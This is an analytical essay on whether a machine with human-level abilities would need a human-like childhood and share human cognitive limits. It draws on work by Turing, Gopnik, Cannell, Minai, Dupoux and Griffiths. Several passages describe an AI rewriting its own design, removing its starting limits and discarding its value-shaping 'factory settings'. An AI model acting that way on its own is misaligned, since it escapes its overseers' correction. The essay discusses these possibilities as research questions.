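# Would an AGI Built to Match Human Cognition Share Human Developmental Constraints?

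## The question and the argument behind it

Children learn to add before they learn to multiply. A teacher explains three times four as four plus four plus four, which a child who cannot yet add will not understand. Multiplication also takes long practice, partly because people can keep only a few numbers in mind at once. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any adult without this learning or practice. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, do learn, but Gonçalves (2024) points out in *Passed the Turing Test* that they can learn to add without being taught addition, and that the skill appears suddenly once a model reaches a certain size, because a sum is either right or wrong.

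Suppose someone built a machine with all the mental abilities of an adult human. Would it have had to go through something like a child's schooling to get them, and would it have an adult's limits too? If so, and if the machine then helped to improve itself, would the background it shared with people keep it from becoming too different from them?

### Abilities and mechanisms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do all the cognitive work a person can do. Mark Gubrud, who first used the term in 1997, wrote that such systems may be modeled on the human brain but do not have to be. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reprints the passage.

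Later definitions specify the abilities in more detail. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a machine to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from about a century of test results, and gives each ability a tenth of the score. The list includes knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, speed and working memory (the ability to hold information in active attention and manipulate it). GPT-4 scored 27% and the newer GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

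A list like this sets minimums. A machine passes the working-memory tests if it can, for example, remember a short string of digits and update it on instruction, and a machine that could hold ten thousand digits would pass too. The human limit is a maximum, so no definition that says "match or exceed" includes it. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) say explicitly that their own list of ten faculties covers what a system can accomplish, not how. They think some aspects of human cognition will probably not matter for artificial systems.

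The phrase "a machine with human cognition" can mean two things. It can mean an ability match, where the system does what people can do by whatever means, or a mechanism match, where it also does those things the way people do, with similar learning and internal organisation. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) draws the same distinction, between "human-level" and "human-like" intelligence, and calls the two logically independent, since a system could reach human level by non-human means, or work in a human-like way and perform badly.

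About forty years ago, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same step-by-step procedure, built from the same basic operations. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with Centaur, a language model further trained on more than ten million choices by people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices in new tasks better than models that researchers designed for those tasks. But it often still fits people's choices after experimenters remove the task instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it does not use what the instructions mean. People do use that meaning, so Centaur's mechanism matches theirs only partly at best, even though its behaviour matches theirs.

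### Three kinds of human limit

Human constraints also differ in kind. A developmental constraint limits how a mind develops by requiring learning to happen in a certain order, at a certain time or with certain experience. One example is having to learn addition before multiplication. Another is the sensitive period, an early stage of learning when missing or distorted experience does lasting damage. A baby who has cataracts for the first months of life may always have poor sight, even after a surgeon removes them.

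Structural constraints apply to the fully developed mind. An adult, for example, can keep only a few items in mind at once and has trouble reading a contract while following a conversation.

Other limits are biological accidents, which come from bodies and evolution rather than from the task of thinking. For example, neurons are slow, and nobody can copy a brain. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists speed and perfect copying among the advantages of digital minds.

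Some limits are hard to classify as either structural constraints or biological accidents. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists memory capacity, along with cell count, energy and signalling speed, among the constraints specific to the human brain, and holds that other possible cognitive systems would avoid some or all of them. If memory capacity includes working memory, then the small number of things a person can hold in mind at once is a structural constraint in people but still a biological accident. Someone who thinks that any general mind must have a narrow working memory will disagree, and much of the dispute is about cases like this one.

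### Turing's child machine

The idea of giving a machine a childhood is as old as the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wanted a program that could pass for a person in a typed conversation, and guessed that it would need no more than about a billion binary digits. Sixty programmers writing a thousand digits a day each might finish in fifty years, if they discarded nothing. Turing wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable" and proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. Turing supposed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that something like it would be easy to program. The experimenter would try one child machine after another and keep the ones that learned well, a process like evolution but faster. As a first approximation, educating the machine would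 take about as much work as educating a human child.

This was a proposal for saving labour. It does not imply that a machine could reach adult abilities only in this way, and Turing allowed that machines might think very differently from people. He also assumed that the machine would need about as much education as a human, although he estimated that the machine equivalents of nerve cells were about a thousand times faster than real ones. However, he expected an educated machine to make mistakes as people do, without being programmed to, because a learned process never gives complete certainty. If he was right, at least one human failing comes from learning itself, and any machine that learns will have it.

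*Child machines*, a 2017 chapter by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, describes what became of the plan. Turing's own attempts were disappointing. The only programmable computers available to him were "paper machines", people following rules with pencil and paper, and the design he tried to train with "pleasure" and "pain" signals learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching. In the 1990s, Rodney Brooks's robot Cog had cameras, microphones and arms, and many people helped train it to reach for objects and play with toys. Javier Movellan's robot toddler Diego-san learned to reach for things and move them to its mouth, and its builders timed its smiles to match those of a four-month-old. Proudfoot concluded that roboticists were still a long way from building a machine with even an infant's social intelligence.

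The systems that did learn to converse follow Turing's advice to build machines that learn, but not his advice to raise them. Gonçalves considers them close to the proof Turing wanted, but adds that they learn very inefficiently, whereas Turing's model was a child's brain, which uses few resources. Some still support raising a machine, now for reasons of safety. *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself* recommends a machine that is brain-like throughout and "reared much like a human child", in the hope that it will be more likely to share human interests.

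### The argument in five steps

An argument behind such hopes goes further than Turing did. It concerns self-improvement, in which an AI system helps make itself or its successors more capable. Self-improvement is recursive when each gain helps produce the next.

1. The AGI has every human cognitive ability.
2. Only a system that develops as people do, and has a similar internal organisation, can have those abilities.
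3. So the AGI shares the human constraints.
4. Self-improvement starts from that system and preserves the constraints.
5. So the AGI's divergence from people is bounded.

The strength of the argument depends on which kind of match step 1 describes. If it is a mechanism match, step 3 is nearly true by definition, since a machine that learns and works like a human mind will have the limits that come from learning and working that way. It is only nearly true because the machine would be similar to a human mind rather than identical, and because it need not share the biological accidents. A close imitation of human learning on a computer could still run fast and be copied. But on this reading step 1 describes one rather special design, and someone could build an AGI in the ordinary sense to which the argument would not apply.

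Suppose instead that step 1 describes an ability match. That is much easier to achieve, and some people think it has already happened. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there" about the company's new model GPT-6 Astra, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither specified a definition or a test. Astra does learn some new things quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments without instructions, it needed on average about half as many actions per level as human solvers, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

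On this reading, the whole argument depends on step 2, an empirical claim that needs evidence. The word "only" makes the claim strong. Richardson and colleagues come close to defending it. They argue that competence comes from attempting, failing and revising. Nobody learns to paint by examining finished paintings, and a system that has seen only the finished products of thought is unlikely to acquire the competence behind them, even if it can reproduce them. Minai (2025), in *Position Paper*, starts from living agents, the only known general intelligence, and concludes that an AGI will also need drives, memory and lifelong learning.

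Neither argument establishes step 3. A machine could do what Richardson and colleagues ask without a human-sized memory or a human-length childhood, by attempting, failing and revising at great speed and keeping a complete record of every attempt. They themselves say that a language model need not share the brain's algorithm. Minai emphasizes animals but thinks that there are infinitely many ways to be generally intelligent. It is also hard to tell from a single example which features are necessary and which are incidental. Chen and colleagues reject step 2 outright. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarizes their view as being that many qualities people associate with human cognition are inessential to general intelligence.

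The two sides may not agree on what would count as a counterexample, so finding one may not settle the question. The calculator shows that a system can multiply without going through human childhood development. A defender of step 2 can reply that the claim was about all the abilities together, in one system that can go on learning, and that a machine with only one or even most of them proves little. That reply is fair as long as the machine still lacks some human ability. But it is unfair to accept step 1 because the machine has the abilities and then accept step 3 as though it also had the mechanisms.

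Step 4 could be false even if the earlier steps were true. People cannot enlarge their working memory by deciding to, so they write things down. But if an AI system can alter its own design, or design a successor from scratch, one of its first changes may be to remove a limit it started with. Genewein and colleagues list recursive improvement as one route from AGI to superintelligence and a change in the basic approach to AI as another. A successor built on a new approach might inherit very little. Minai makes a related point about good behaviour, that an agent's "factory settings" could wear away over a long life of learning, or the agent could discard them on purpose.

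### What it would mean to move away from people

Divergence means growing difference from people, and a system can diverge in ability, in representation or in motive. These need separate measurements.

To measure ability, Burnell and colleagues propose giving a machine and a large sample of adults the same tasks and reporting the share of people the machine outperforms. This works well up to the human range but not beyond it, because a machine that outperforms everyone in the sample scores 100% however far ahead it is.

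A representation is the internal pattern a brain or network uses to stand for something in the world. Representational similarity is the degree to which two systems arrange the same items in the same way, for instance by both placing dogs nearer to wolves than to teapots. It does not measure shared values, since two chess players may see the board in the same way and want opposite outcomes.

A system's motives are what it tends to pursue. Burnell and colleagues call such tendencies propensities and treat them as something to evaluate separately from capabilities. The constraints in step 3 may do little to shape motives, since all humans grow up slowly and have small working memories, yet they differ widely in what they live for. Partly copying the brain may not help much either. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) raises the concern that a brain-inspired AGI could lack the safeguards that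 an exact copy of a human brain would keep.

*The Trap of Presumed Equivalence* (2024) uses a formula to argue against step 5. The distance between human intelligence and an evolving artificial one is d₀ + f, where d₀ is the initial distance, already more than zero, and f is what later evolution adds. According to the paper, the differences that could result have no obvious bound. The formula does not prove this conjecture, since f might level off. A defender of step 5 has to show that it does, and for which kind of divergence. One way to argue for some such bound without steps 1 to 4 would be to appeal to universality, the claimed power of a mind to understand anything that can be understood, given time and tools.

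Different evidence bears on different steps. For structural constraints, experiments on working memory and multitasking test step 2 by checking whether the limits appear in any system with general abilities or only in brains. For developmental constraints, work on stages and sensitive periods in learning machines tests the same step. Step 3 depends partly on how far an artificial childhood could be shortened, because a fixed order of lessons is not much of a constraint if a machine can finish them in a week. Step 4 depends on what systems keep when they learn from their own activity. The evidence for step 5 concerns whether more capable systems come to represent the world as people do, and whether human-like learning also produces human-like motives.

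## The case that a mind with human abilities must grow up

Human childhood is long and takes a lot of energy. Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by the age of about seven, but even in foraging societies children cannot support themselves until they are at least fifteen. A four-year-old's brain uses more than 60% of the child's energy at rest, compared with about 20% in an adult. In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, the psychologist Gopnik (2020) argues that such a demanding childhood probably has a use. If it does, and if any mind with human abilities would need the same thing, then at least the part of step 2 about development is true.

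### A protected time to search

Gopnik thinks childhood helps with a problem every learner has, which computer scientists call the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. Someone who returns to a restaurant they know will get a good meal but learn nothing, while a new restaurant may be worse or may become their favourite. In realistically complicated situations, finding the perfect balance would take too much computation, so learners use rules of thumb. Most of these start with exploring and move gradually towards exploiting, because a learner knows least at the beginning and information is more useful when there is more time to use it.

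The same trade-off applies to ideas. Someone who makes only small improvements to a theory can get stuck, like a walker in fog who only steps uphill and ends up on the nearest hill instead of the mountain a mile away. A search method called simulated annealing reduces this risk. It starts "hot", with large random jumps that often make things worse, and then "cools" until it accepts only small improvements. Gopnik compares children to the hot phase and adults to the cool one. Children are playful, distractible and bad at planning, but they consider possibilities that adults ignore. They can do this because someone else feeds and protects them.

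Gopnik's laboratory has found a few tasks in which children do better than adults. One uses a box that lights up when the right blocks are on it. The experimenters showed some participants that single blocks worked and showed other participants that only combinations did, then gave everyone ambiguous evidence about new blocks. Children and adults were equally good at applying the single-block rule, which both groups had thought more likely from the start, but children were much better at applying the combination rule. In another task, some blocks earned rewards and others caused losses. The blocks that caused losses might be those that were both black and striped. After one loss, adults tended to avoid every black block, so they never discovered the real rule. Preschoolers kept trying all the blocks and learned it.

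The pattern also appears across species. Birds, mammals and even insects with longer childhoods and more parental care tend to have larger brains for their size and to rely more on learning, although there are exceptions. Chickens, for example, are competent soon after hatching and mature quickly, but their abilities are narrow.

None of this shows that a machine needs a childhood. Gopnik acknowledges that the link might be a by-product, since a big brain may simply take a long time to grow. She also points out other ways to divide exploring from exploiting. Honeybees give the two jobs to different individuals, scouts and workers. A learning program can do both within a single task, by choosing at random at first and less randomly later.

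Giron, Ciranka and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization*, tested the cooling analogy on 281 people aged 5 to 55. Each participant had 25 choices to collect rewards from a grid of 64 tiles, where neighbouring tiles gave similar rewards. How far people generalised from one tile to others, how much they sought out uncertain tiles, and how randomly they chose all changed quickly in childhood and then levelled off, which fits the analogy. But the youngest children, who explored the most, found worse tiles than older participants did, so their extra exploration did not help them in this task. The researchers also had optimisation programs adjust the same three settings. The most successful program followed a path much like human development and ended up about as good at the task as adults, so a program can go through this cooling process without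 being a child.

Copying the human order of development can even make an agent perform worse. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026) trained simple agents to find keys and open doors in small grid worlds. Besides a reward for finishing, agents could get small rewards for making something happen, reaching unfamiliar situations and being near the goal, which stand for the motives of newborns, older infants and adolescents respectively. Agents that received these extra rewards in the human order scored zero on both tasks, while agents rewarded only for finishing averaged 0.67 and 0.87, where a perfect score is just under 1. An evolutionary search for better schedules always put novelty first, and its best results were 0.74 and 0.90. However, agents that received all three extra rewards in equal amounts throughout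 also scored zero, so the rewards may have distracted the agents whatever their order. Two toy tasks also provide little evidence about human childhood.

Pretraining may already do for AI models what infancy does for humans. Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024), in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, note that newborn humans do not have especially immature brains, since human birth comes relatively late in a comparison of 271 events in brain development across 18 mammals. Yet a foal walks on the day it is born and a child at about one year. They propose that babies spend the helpless months learning general patterns from what they see and hear, before they put those patterns to use. Similarly, AI companies pretrain a model to predict huge amounts of text or images before they adapt it to any task. The resulting foundation model can then learn new tasks from a few examples.

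If that is right, a weak version of step 2 may be true: a general mind has to learn broadly before it can do many particular things well. But language models already meet this requirement without parents, play or a body, so few human constraints follow from it. Gopnik, in *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, goes further, suggesting that an exploratory childhood may be the key to human creativity. She concludes that genuinely understanding intelligence requires a developmental perspective. That could be true of understanding human intelligence even if engineers can build another kind without that perspective.

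### A learning machine that needs an education

A different argument for step 2 starts from how the brain works. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Cannell, 2015) argues that a baby starts with a general learning method, a simple reward system, a rough brain layout and a few basic circuits, and learns almost everything else. Cannell estimates that 99.999% of the information in an adult mind comes from culture. He contrasts this view with one that evolutionary psychologists made popular, that evolution has equipped people with many specialised mental programs, for recognising faces, choosing mates and so on.

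The best evidence for the second view comes from brains with unusual inputs. In 2000, researchers rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the region that normally handles sound. The region learned to process visual input, though not quite as well as normal visual cortex. Some blind people navigate by clicking and listening for echoes, which they process mainly in regions that other people use for sight. Cannell adds that genes can hold only limited information, so evolution would have favored encoding a way of learning and leaving the details to experience.

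Cannell has also argued that the brain is close to the best possible learning machine for its power supply, which he puts at about ten watts. In both brains and advanced chips, most of the energy goes into sending signals along wires. By his estimate, the brain uses about 10¹⁴ switching events a second, while a graphics chip uses perhaps 10¹⁸. If evolution has found nearly the best design, engineers who want an efficient AGI will arrive at something like it. Because that design starts with almost no built-in knowledge, they will have to educate it. Cannell suggests doing this in simulated worlds, beginning with ones that have no computers, and not telling the AI that its world is a simulation.

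One commenter on the essay objected that the same brain regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and that damage to one region can cause a specific disability, such as face blindness, which people often never fully overcome. The commenter added that many mammals can do complicated things straight after birth. Cannell replied that damaging hardware destroys whatever software it holds, learned or not, and that small, short-lived animals have less to gain from learning. These answers are reasonable, but they only reconcile the objections with his view. The ferret experiments are stronger evidence, but they show that the cortex is flexible, not how much of human thought depends on the parts of the brain that evolution did specify, including the reward system.

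Even if Cannell is right about the brain, his conclusion about AGI does not follow. A design that is nearly perfect at ten watts may not be the best one for a data centre that uses millions of times more power. A brain organised differently might also get more intelligence out of the same number of switching events. Cannell expects machines to go far beyond the brain eventually, though with similar algorithms.

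Cannell's account of learning raises another problem for step 2. He holds that what a general learner becomes depends in the end only on its data, so it becomes a visual system if it trains on images and a speech recogniser if it trains on speech. If so, a general learner that trains on adults' writing might acquire adult abilities without first acquiring childish ones. And if the mind is software, as he says, one machine could be educated and what it learned copied to all the others. He has given a good reason to expect that an AGI will learn most of what it knows, but that is a much weaker claim than that it must grow up.

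### Parts that any agent would need

Minai argues from the parts that an intelligent agent needs, whatever it runs on, and does not claim that one algorithm explains the brain. The agent has to turn large amounts of sensory information into a usable picture of its surroundings and connect what it perceives to what it does. It needs drives, because without curiosity or a sense of self-preservation it would not last long in a dangerous and changing world. It also needs memory and a world model, an internal understanding of how things behave that lets it tell what is likely from what is impossible. The agent builds this model by acting in the world and improves it throughout its life.

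One of Minai's examples is a robot waiter, which must make and revise its own plans because nobody can tell it in advance about every spilled drink or angry customer. Minai thinks language models do have world models, but that they learned them from text and images. He compares this to "book learning" and thinks it explains why they often fail at simple tasks.

Part of this argument is true by definition, because Minai defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment on its own behalf, and such an agent needs drives. But an AGI in the ordinary sense might do its cognitive work only when someone asks. Whether it could do all of that work without wanting anything is an open question that a definition cannot settle.

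The list of parts also leaves a great deal open. It includes memory but doesn't specify how much an agent needs, or whether it must forget. Nor does including a world model mean that an agent must learn about falling objects before it learns about money. Minai himself expects AGI agents to take on more and more features of living things, but perhaps "in radically non-biological ways". Their bodies and senses may differ from ours, and so may their affordances, the possibilities for action that an environment offers a particular agent. A staircase, for example, gives a person a way up but is no use to a fish. An AGI might have direct access to computer networks, copy its own mind and never age as animals do. Minai writes that such agents could be "alien intelligences", with thoughts and values that people cannot understand.

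So Minai accepts something like the first half of step 2, that an AGI must learn from its own experience, but rejects step 3. Consistent with this, he advises engineers to make AGI more like animals and to teach it values in stages as it develops, so that people and machines can understand each other. The advice to make AGI more like animals would be unnecessary if every AGI had to be like an animal anyway.

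### Learning without engineers

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) give the most detailed proposal for a machine that develops. They claim that current AI models learn "essentially *nothing*" once they are in use. A child decides what to look at, when to try something and when to ask for help, but engineers make those decisions for an AI model and must rebuild or adapt it when the world changes.

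Their design has three parts. System A learns from observation. Babies of six months can tell monkeys' faces apart, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces and lost the skill. This kind of learning works well with large amounts of data, but it includes no way to choose which data to get next, and it has trouble separating causes from coincidences. System B learns from action. Babies learn to walk by rolling, crawling and wobbling until something works, rather than by copying adults. Learning by action can produce completely new solutions, but it often takes an enormous number of attempts.

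The two systems can help each other. System A can predict the effects of actions, so System B has fewer to try. System B can find informative things for System A to observe, as a baby does when it turns towards a voice.

System M is a controller that switches between these ways of learning. It monitors a few simple signals, such as surprise and uncertainty, rather than the sights and sounds themselves, and connects or disconnects the other parts. The brain does something similar in sleep, when it blocks most sensory input, stops the muscles from acting, and replays memories to learn from them. Language models have no such controller of their own. Engineers plan the order in advance, spending a long time training them to predict text and then switching them to learning from rewards.

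Dupoux and colleagues would use simulated evolution to design System M. A machine's starting design, φ, is the equivalent of its genes. It determines the controller M and the initial states of the two learners, A₀ and B₀. During the machine's lifetime, the learners update repeatedly through contact with an environment, while M stays fixed. At the end, a function L measures how badly the whole life went, and evolution searches for a φ that lowers L. Each life provides one data point, so the process might need millions of simulated lives.

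The proposed machine would have a real childhood, but nobody has built one, and Dupoux and colleagues think fully autonomous learners are probably decades away. They recommend their approach without saying it is the only one, and describe it as inspired by natural intelligence but "not strictly bound to replicate it".

Their claim about current systems is also becoming less true. In October 2026, two Google researchers described a method that gives a language model a "sleep" phase, in which it moves what it has learned during use into its weights, the numbers that store its long-term knowledge. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* reports that the model learned to translate several new languages one after another with almost no loss of the earlier ones. LeCun himself has worked on a robot's world model that adjusts during planning,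 for instance when an object turns out to be lighter than expected, according to NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026). *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) finds that models can take in newer data with less forgetting than earlier research suggested.

Companies also have a reason to keep models frozen. They test a particular set of weights for safety and performance, and any change makes those tests out of date. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies this loss of certification, rather than computing time, as the main drawback of letting a model continue to learn. So the inability to keep learning that Dupoux and colleagues describe is partly a choice companies make.

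They are still right that people control how these systems learn. The Google method follows training rules that people wrote, and no existing method suits every situation. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares several methods and finds that changing a model's instructions works quickly for a new task but makes the model worse at later ones, while learning from rewards is best for updating facts but sensitive to errors in the rewards. At present, engineers choose which method to use. Retaining experience can also cause mistakes. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) finds that agents that retain experience from earlier tasks waste less time exploring but sometimes skip checks that the current task needs. The adults in Gopnik's block experiment made a similar mistake.

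The best argument for Dupoux and colleagues' position is that learning is itself a human ability. A machine that could do everything an adult can do except learn a new job would not be an AGI, which rules out a permanently frozen model. This does not show that the machine must have had a childhood, because engineers could, in principle, give it an adult's ability to learn without the history that produces that ability in humans.

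### Raising a machine

Ted Chiang's story "The Lifecycle of Software Objects" contains the boldest claim that such a mind needs a childhood. Ana, one of the characters who raise digital creatures called digients from infancy, decides that common sense that takes a person twenty years to acquire will take a digient twenty years too, because "experience is algorithmically incompressible". Stinson quotes the line in *Raising an AI Teenager* to support the view that understanding the world requires experiencing it, as when someone learns the word "cup" by drinking from one.

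A file is incompressible if no shorter description can reproduce it. A page of random digits is usually incompressible, while a page of zeros can be described in a few words. Much of a human life is repetitive, so it can be compressed too. People also forget most of what happens to them and keep the lessons, so what an adult knows must take up far less room than the experience it came from. Ana could reply that nobody knows which experiences matter until they have had them all. That may be true for the first digient, but the second could start with a copy of what the first had learned and have common sense without spending twenty years acquiring it. At most, then, the claim that experience is incompressible shows that somebody has to have the experience.

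Attempts to raise real machines have made little progress. Stefik and Price (2024), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, support the approach and explain why with a mistake made by an early captioning program. The program described a photograph of a bronze statue as a man riding a horse down a street. A child who has played with toy animals and ridden on a merry-go-round knows that some horses are not real, and that a real one would not stand still on a pedestal. Stefik and Price want machines to acquire this sort of knowledge through their own bodies, starting with simple innate skills and building on them.

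By their own account, however, the abilities of such machines did not surpass those of infants. The machines could recognise and handle objects, but their main gaps were in gestures, speech, reading and writing, through which children learn most of what other people know. A machine that stops developing before it can communicate therefore cannot be schooled. Language models have the opposite problem, because they begin with what people have written down without first going through the early years of development.

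Researchers continue to work on early development. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes robots that choose their own goals according to where they are making progress, so that each skill helps them learn the next. It says that robots "may benefit" from developmental constraints, a much weaker claim than that they need them. In a contest to build machines with an infant's common sense, a team from MIT succeeded on 98% of the tasks, MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reports. The team combined a neural network with a statistical method for working out what an agent wants, so the result shows that a machine can match infants on some tasks, but not that it must grow up to do so.

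Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, calls the human child the only known learning system that starts with less than full human intelligence and reliably grows into it. That is a good reason to study children, and perhaps to imitate them. Children also learn from far less data than any language model. But language models, which were not raised as children are, have come closer than any other machines so far to the full range of human abilities.

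## The case that human limits are accidents of biology

People can learn a new word from a few examples, split a big job into smaller ones and teach each other what they know. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces these apparent signs of intelligence to three limits: people have little time to learn, only one brain each to think with, and no way to copy the contents of one brain into another. If he is right, a machine without those limits might reach human abilities by a different route, and step 2 would be false.

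### Three shortages

People have less than a million hours in which to learn, and they must learn some things much faster. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would be killed before seeing them all. People therefore rely heavily on inductive biases, which are all the influences on a learner's conclusions other than the data. Machines can often use more data instead. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on over 400 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A person talking day and night at 150 words a minute would need more than 5,000 years to say that much.

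People break problems into parts because their computation is limited. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube use about 50 moves and aim for intermediate goals, such as finishing one side. Computers have shown that 20 moves are always enough, but the shortest solutions form a huge lookup table with little pattern, while the human methods fit in a short booklet. In the board game Go, experts have found some computer moves alien because they could not see their purpose. The program chose those moves for a small expected advantage many turns later.

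Griffiths expresses the trade-off in a formula. The value of a line of thought c is

maxₐ E_c[u(a)] − cost(c)

The first term is the expected usefulness, u, of the best action a that the thinking identifies, and the second is the resources the thinking uses. When thinking uses a lot of resources, a rough rule that quickly gives a decent answer can have the highest value. This may be why people strike psychologists as error-prone and computer scientists as impressively versatile. As the resources needed for thinking fall towards zero, the reason for using the rough rule disappears.

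The third limit is on communication. When a person dies, whatever they have not passed on is lost, whereas a program could send its experience to another copy of itself before it is destroyed. People work around this limit with language, teaching and writing. Griffiths points out that machines need these only if they cannot exchange data directly.

No real machine has unlimited computation, so machines will need shortcuts too, though perhaps not the ones that suit a brain. An AGI would also have to learn quickly from a few examples, because adults can. But it could have this ability without having a short life. In metalearning, engineers train a network on many small tasks so that it becomes good at learning new ones. One method looks for starting weights w that minimise

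Σₜ Lₜ(w − α∇Lₜ(w))

Here Lₜ is the network's error on task t, and the expression in brackets gives the network's weights after one small learning step on that task, where α sets the step size. The best w is a starting point from which a little practice at any of the tasks greatly improves performance. Griffiths compares the search for w to evolution and the single step to a lifetime of learning. The shortage of data is permanent for a person but is a training exercise for the machine.

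Griffiths thinks some machines would face all three human limits. His example is a space probe, which has to act by itself, on little power and with slow, weak radio contact, and might come to think somewhat as people do. But the resemblance would come from the probe's situation, not its intelligence, and even a probe could be fully trained before launch.

### What a digital mind could do without

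Three older works list more specifically what a machine might gain by not being an animal: Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints Bostrom's list. The three lists overlap a good deal.

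All three include speed. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. The brain can therefore fit only about a hundred consecutive steps into anything it does in under a second, so it has to do many things in parallel. Signals also travel slowly along nerves, at no more than 120 metres a second. Bostrom calculates that a brain can fill only about a tenth of a cubic metre if any two parts are to exchange signals within a hundredth of a second. An electronic system with the same delay could be the size of a dwarf planet.

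Sotala notes that a mind running just 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month on them every year. But extra processors do not always make a mind faster. If a fraction f of a task can run in parallel, n processors speed it up by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/n). If f is 90%, even a million processors make the task only about ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth must still run in sequence. Sotala suggests that a mind might use the spare processors to consider more things at once.

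Memory is a second human constraint that an AGI might not share. Bostrom puts human working memory at four or five chunks, and cites an estimate that an adult's long-term memory holds about a billion bits, roughly a hundredth of what a cheap smartphone held in 2014. He warns against comparing working memory directly with a computer's RAM. A better comparison may be with a language model's context, the text it is processing. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared the two in a 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, and called what a model retains from training a "hazy recollection". Patel calculated that one model, Llama 3, stores about 35 million times as much information for each token in its context as for each token it trained on. The context can include a whole chapter of a book, far more than a person can hold in mind.

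Every human has to start learning from nothing, and copying removes this constraint, which matters most to the argument about childhood. A human takes nine months to be born and then two or three decades to become productive, and Sotala puts the cost of the first 18 years in the United States at $216,000 to $252,000. A digital mind needs only enough hardware for each new copy, so at most the first AGI would need a long education.

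Digital minds might also share skills without copying a whole mind. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program that merge their databases every hour, so that each knows whatever the others have just learned. He expects that the first emulations of human brains could not do this, because their memories would not be stored in a standard format.

The last advantage is that a digital mind could edit itself. People cannot rewire their own brains, but a digital mind might replace one of its methods with a better one, or test a change on thousands of copies and keep whichever worked. Better algorithms can bring larger gains than better hardware. Sotala cites a benchmark planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms for about 43,000. Yudkowsky compares human programmers to blind painters, who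 have to place one dot at a time, and suggests giving an AI a sense for code, as people have a sense of sight. An AI could also add hardware. By Yudkowsky's figures, evolution took five million years to enlarge the front of the human brain sixfold relative to that of other primates. Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows sixfold in under four years.

Sotala points out that most of the advantages other than speed and copying depend on minds being easy to understand and change. If general intelligence is a large collection of special tricks, as he thinks possible, improving it may be slow.

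Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind give a similar but more cautious table of digital advantages. Its six entries are faster input and output, faster processing, larger working memory, the ability to move from one computer to another, exact copying, and sharing of experience. A language model can already take in several books in seconds. The main advantage missing from the table is the ability to edit one's own design. The table includes only advantages that grow as computers become more powerful, and more computing power does not by itself give a mind the knowledge to redesign itself. Genewein and colleagues discuss recursive improvement separately, as a possibility. On sharing experience, they caution that watching a recording of someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make good ones.

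The entries differ in how strongly they count against step 2. Speed and copying remove only limits that are clearly accidents of biology, and even a mechanism match could escape those. Memory is a less certain case, because a small working memory may have a use nobody has identified yet. Skill sharing and editing depend on the design, and would be hardest for a machine that closely copied the brain. A machine built to work like a person could therefore keep some human constraints that other machines would escape.

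Yudkowsky himself warned that the strengths of computers might not carry over to minds that run on them. He compared judging a real AI by what is typical of computers to judging people by what is typical of amoebas. Language models support his warning in one respect, since they run on chips that count perfectly but were known for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry".

### Limits that may be useful

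A different objection is that some human abilities exist because of human limits. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by Neil Lawrence, who compares how much a mind can process internally with how much it can take in or put out. Because people think a great deal but communicate slowly, they have to summarise the world, form general ideas, and guess what others know so that a few words will be enough. A machine that can transmit everything may never need to summarise, so it may never learn how.

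Karpathy similarly suspects that language models depend too much on memorised facts. He told Patel that they might cope better with unfamiliar problems if they had memorised less, and that he would like to remove much of their knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving methods.

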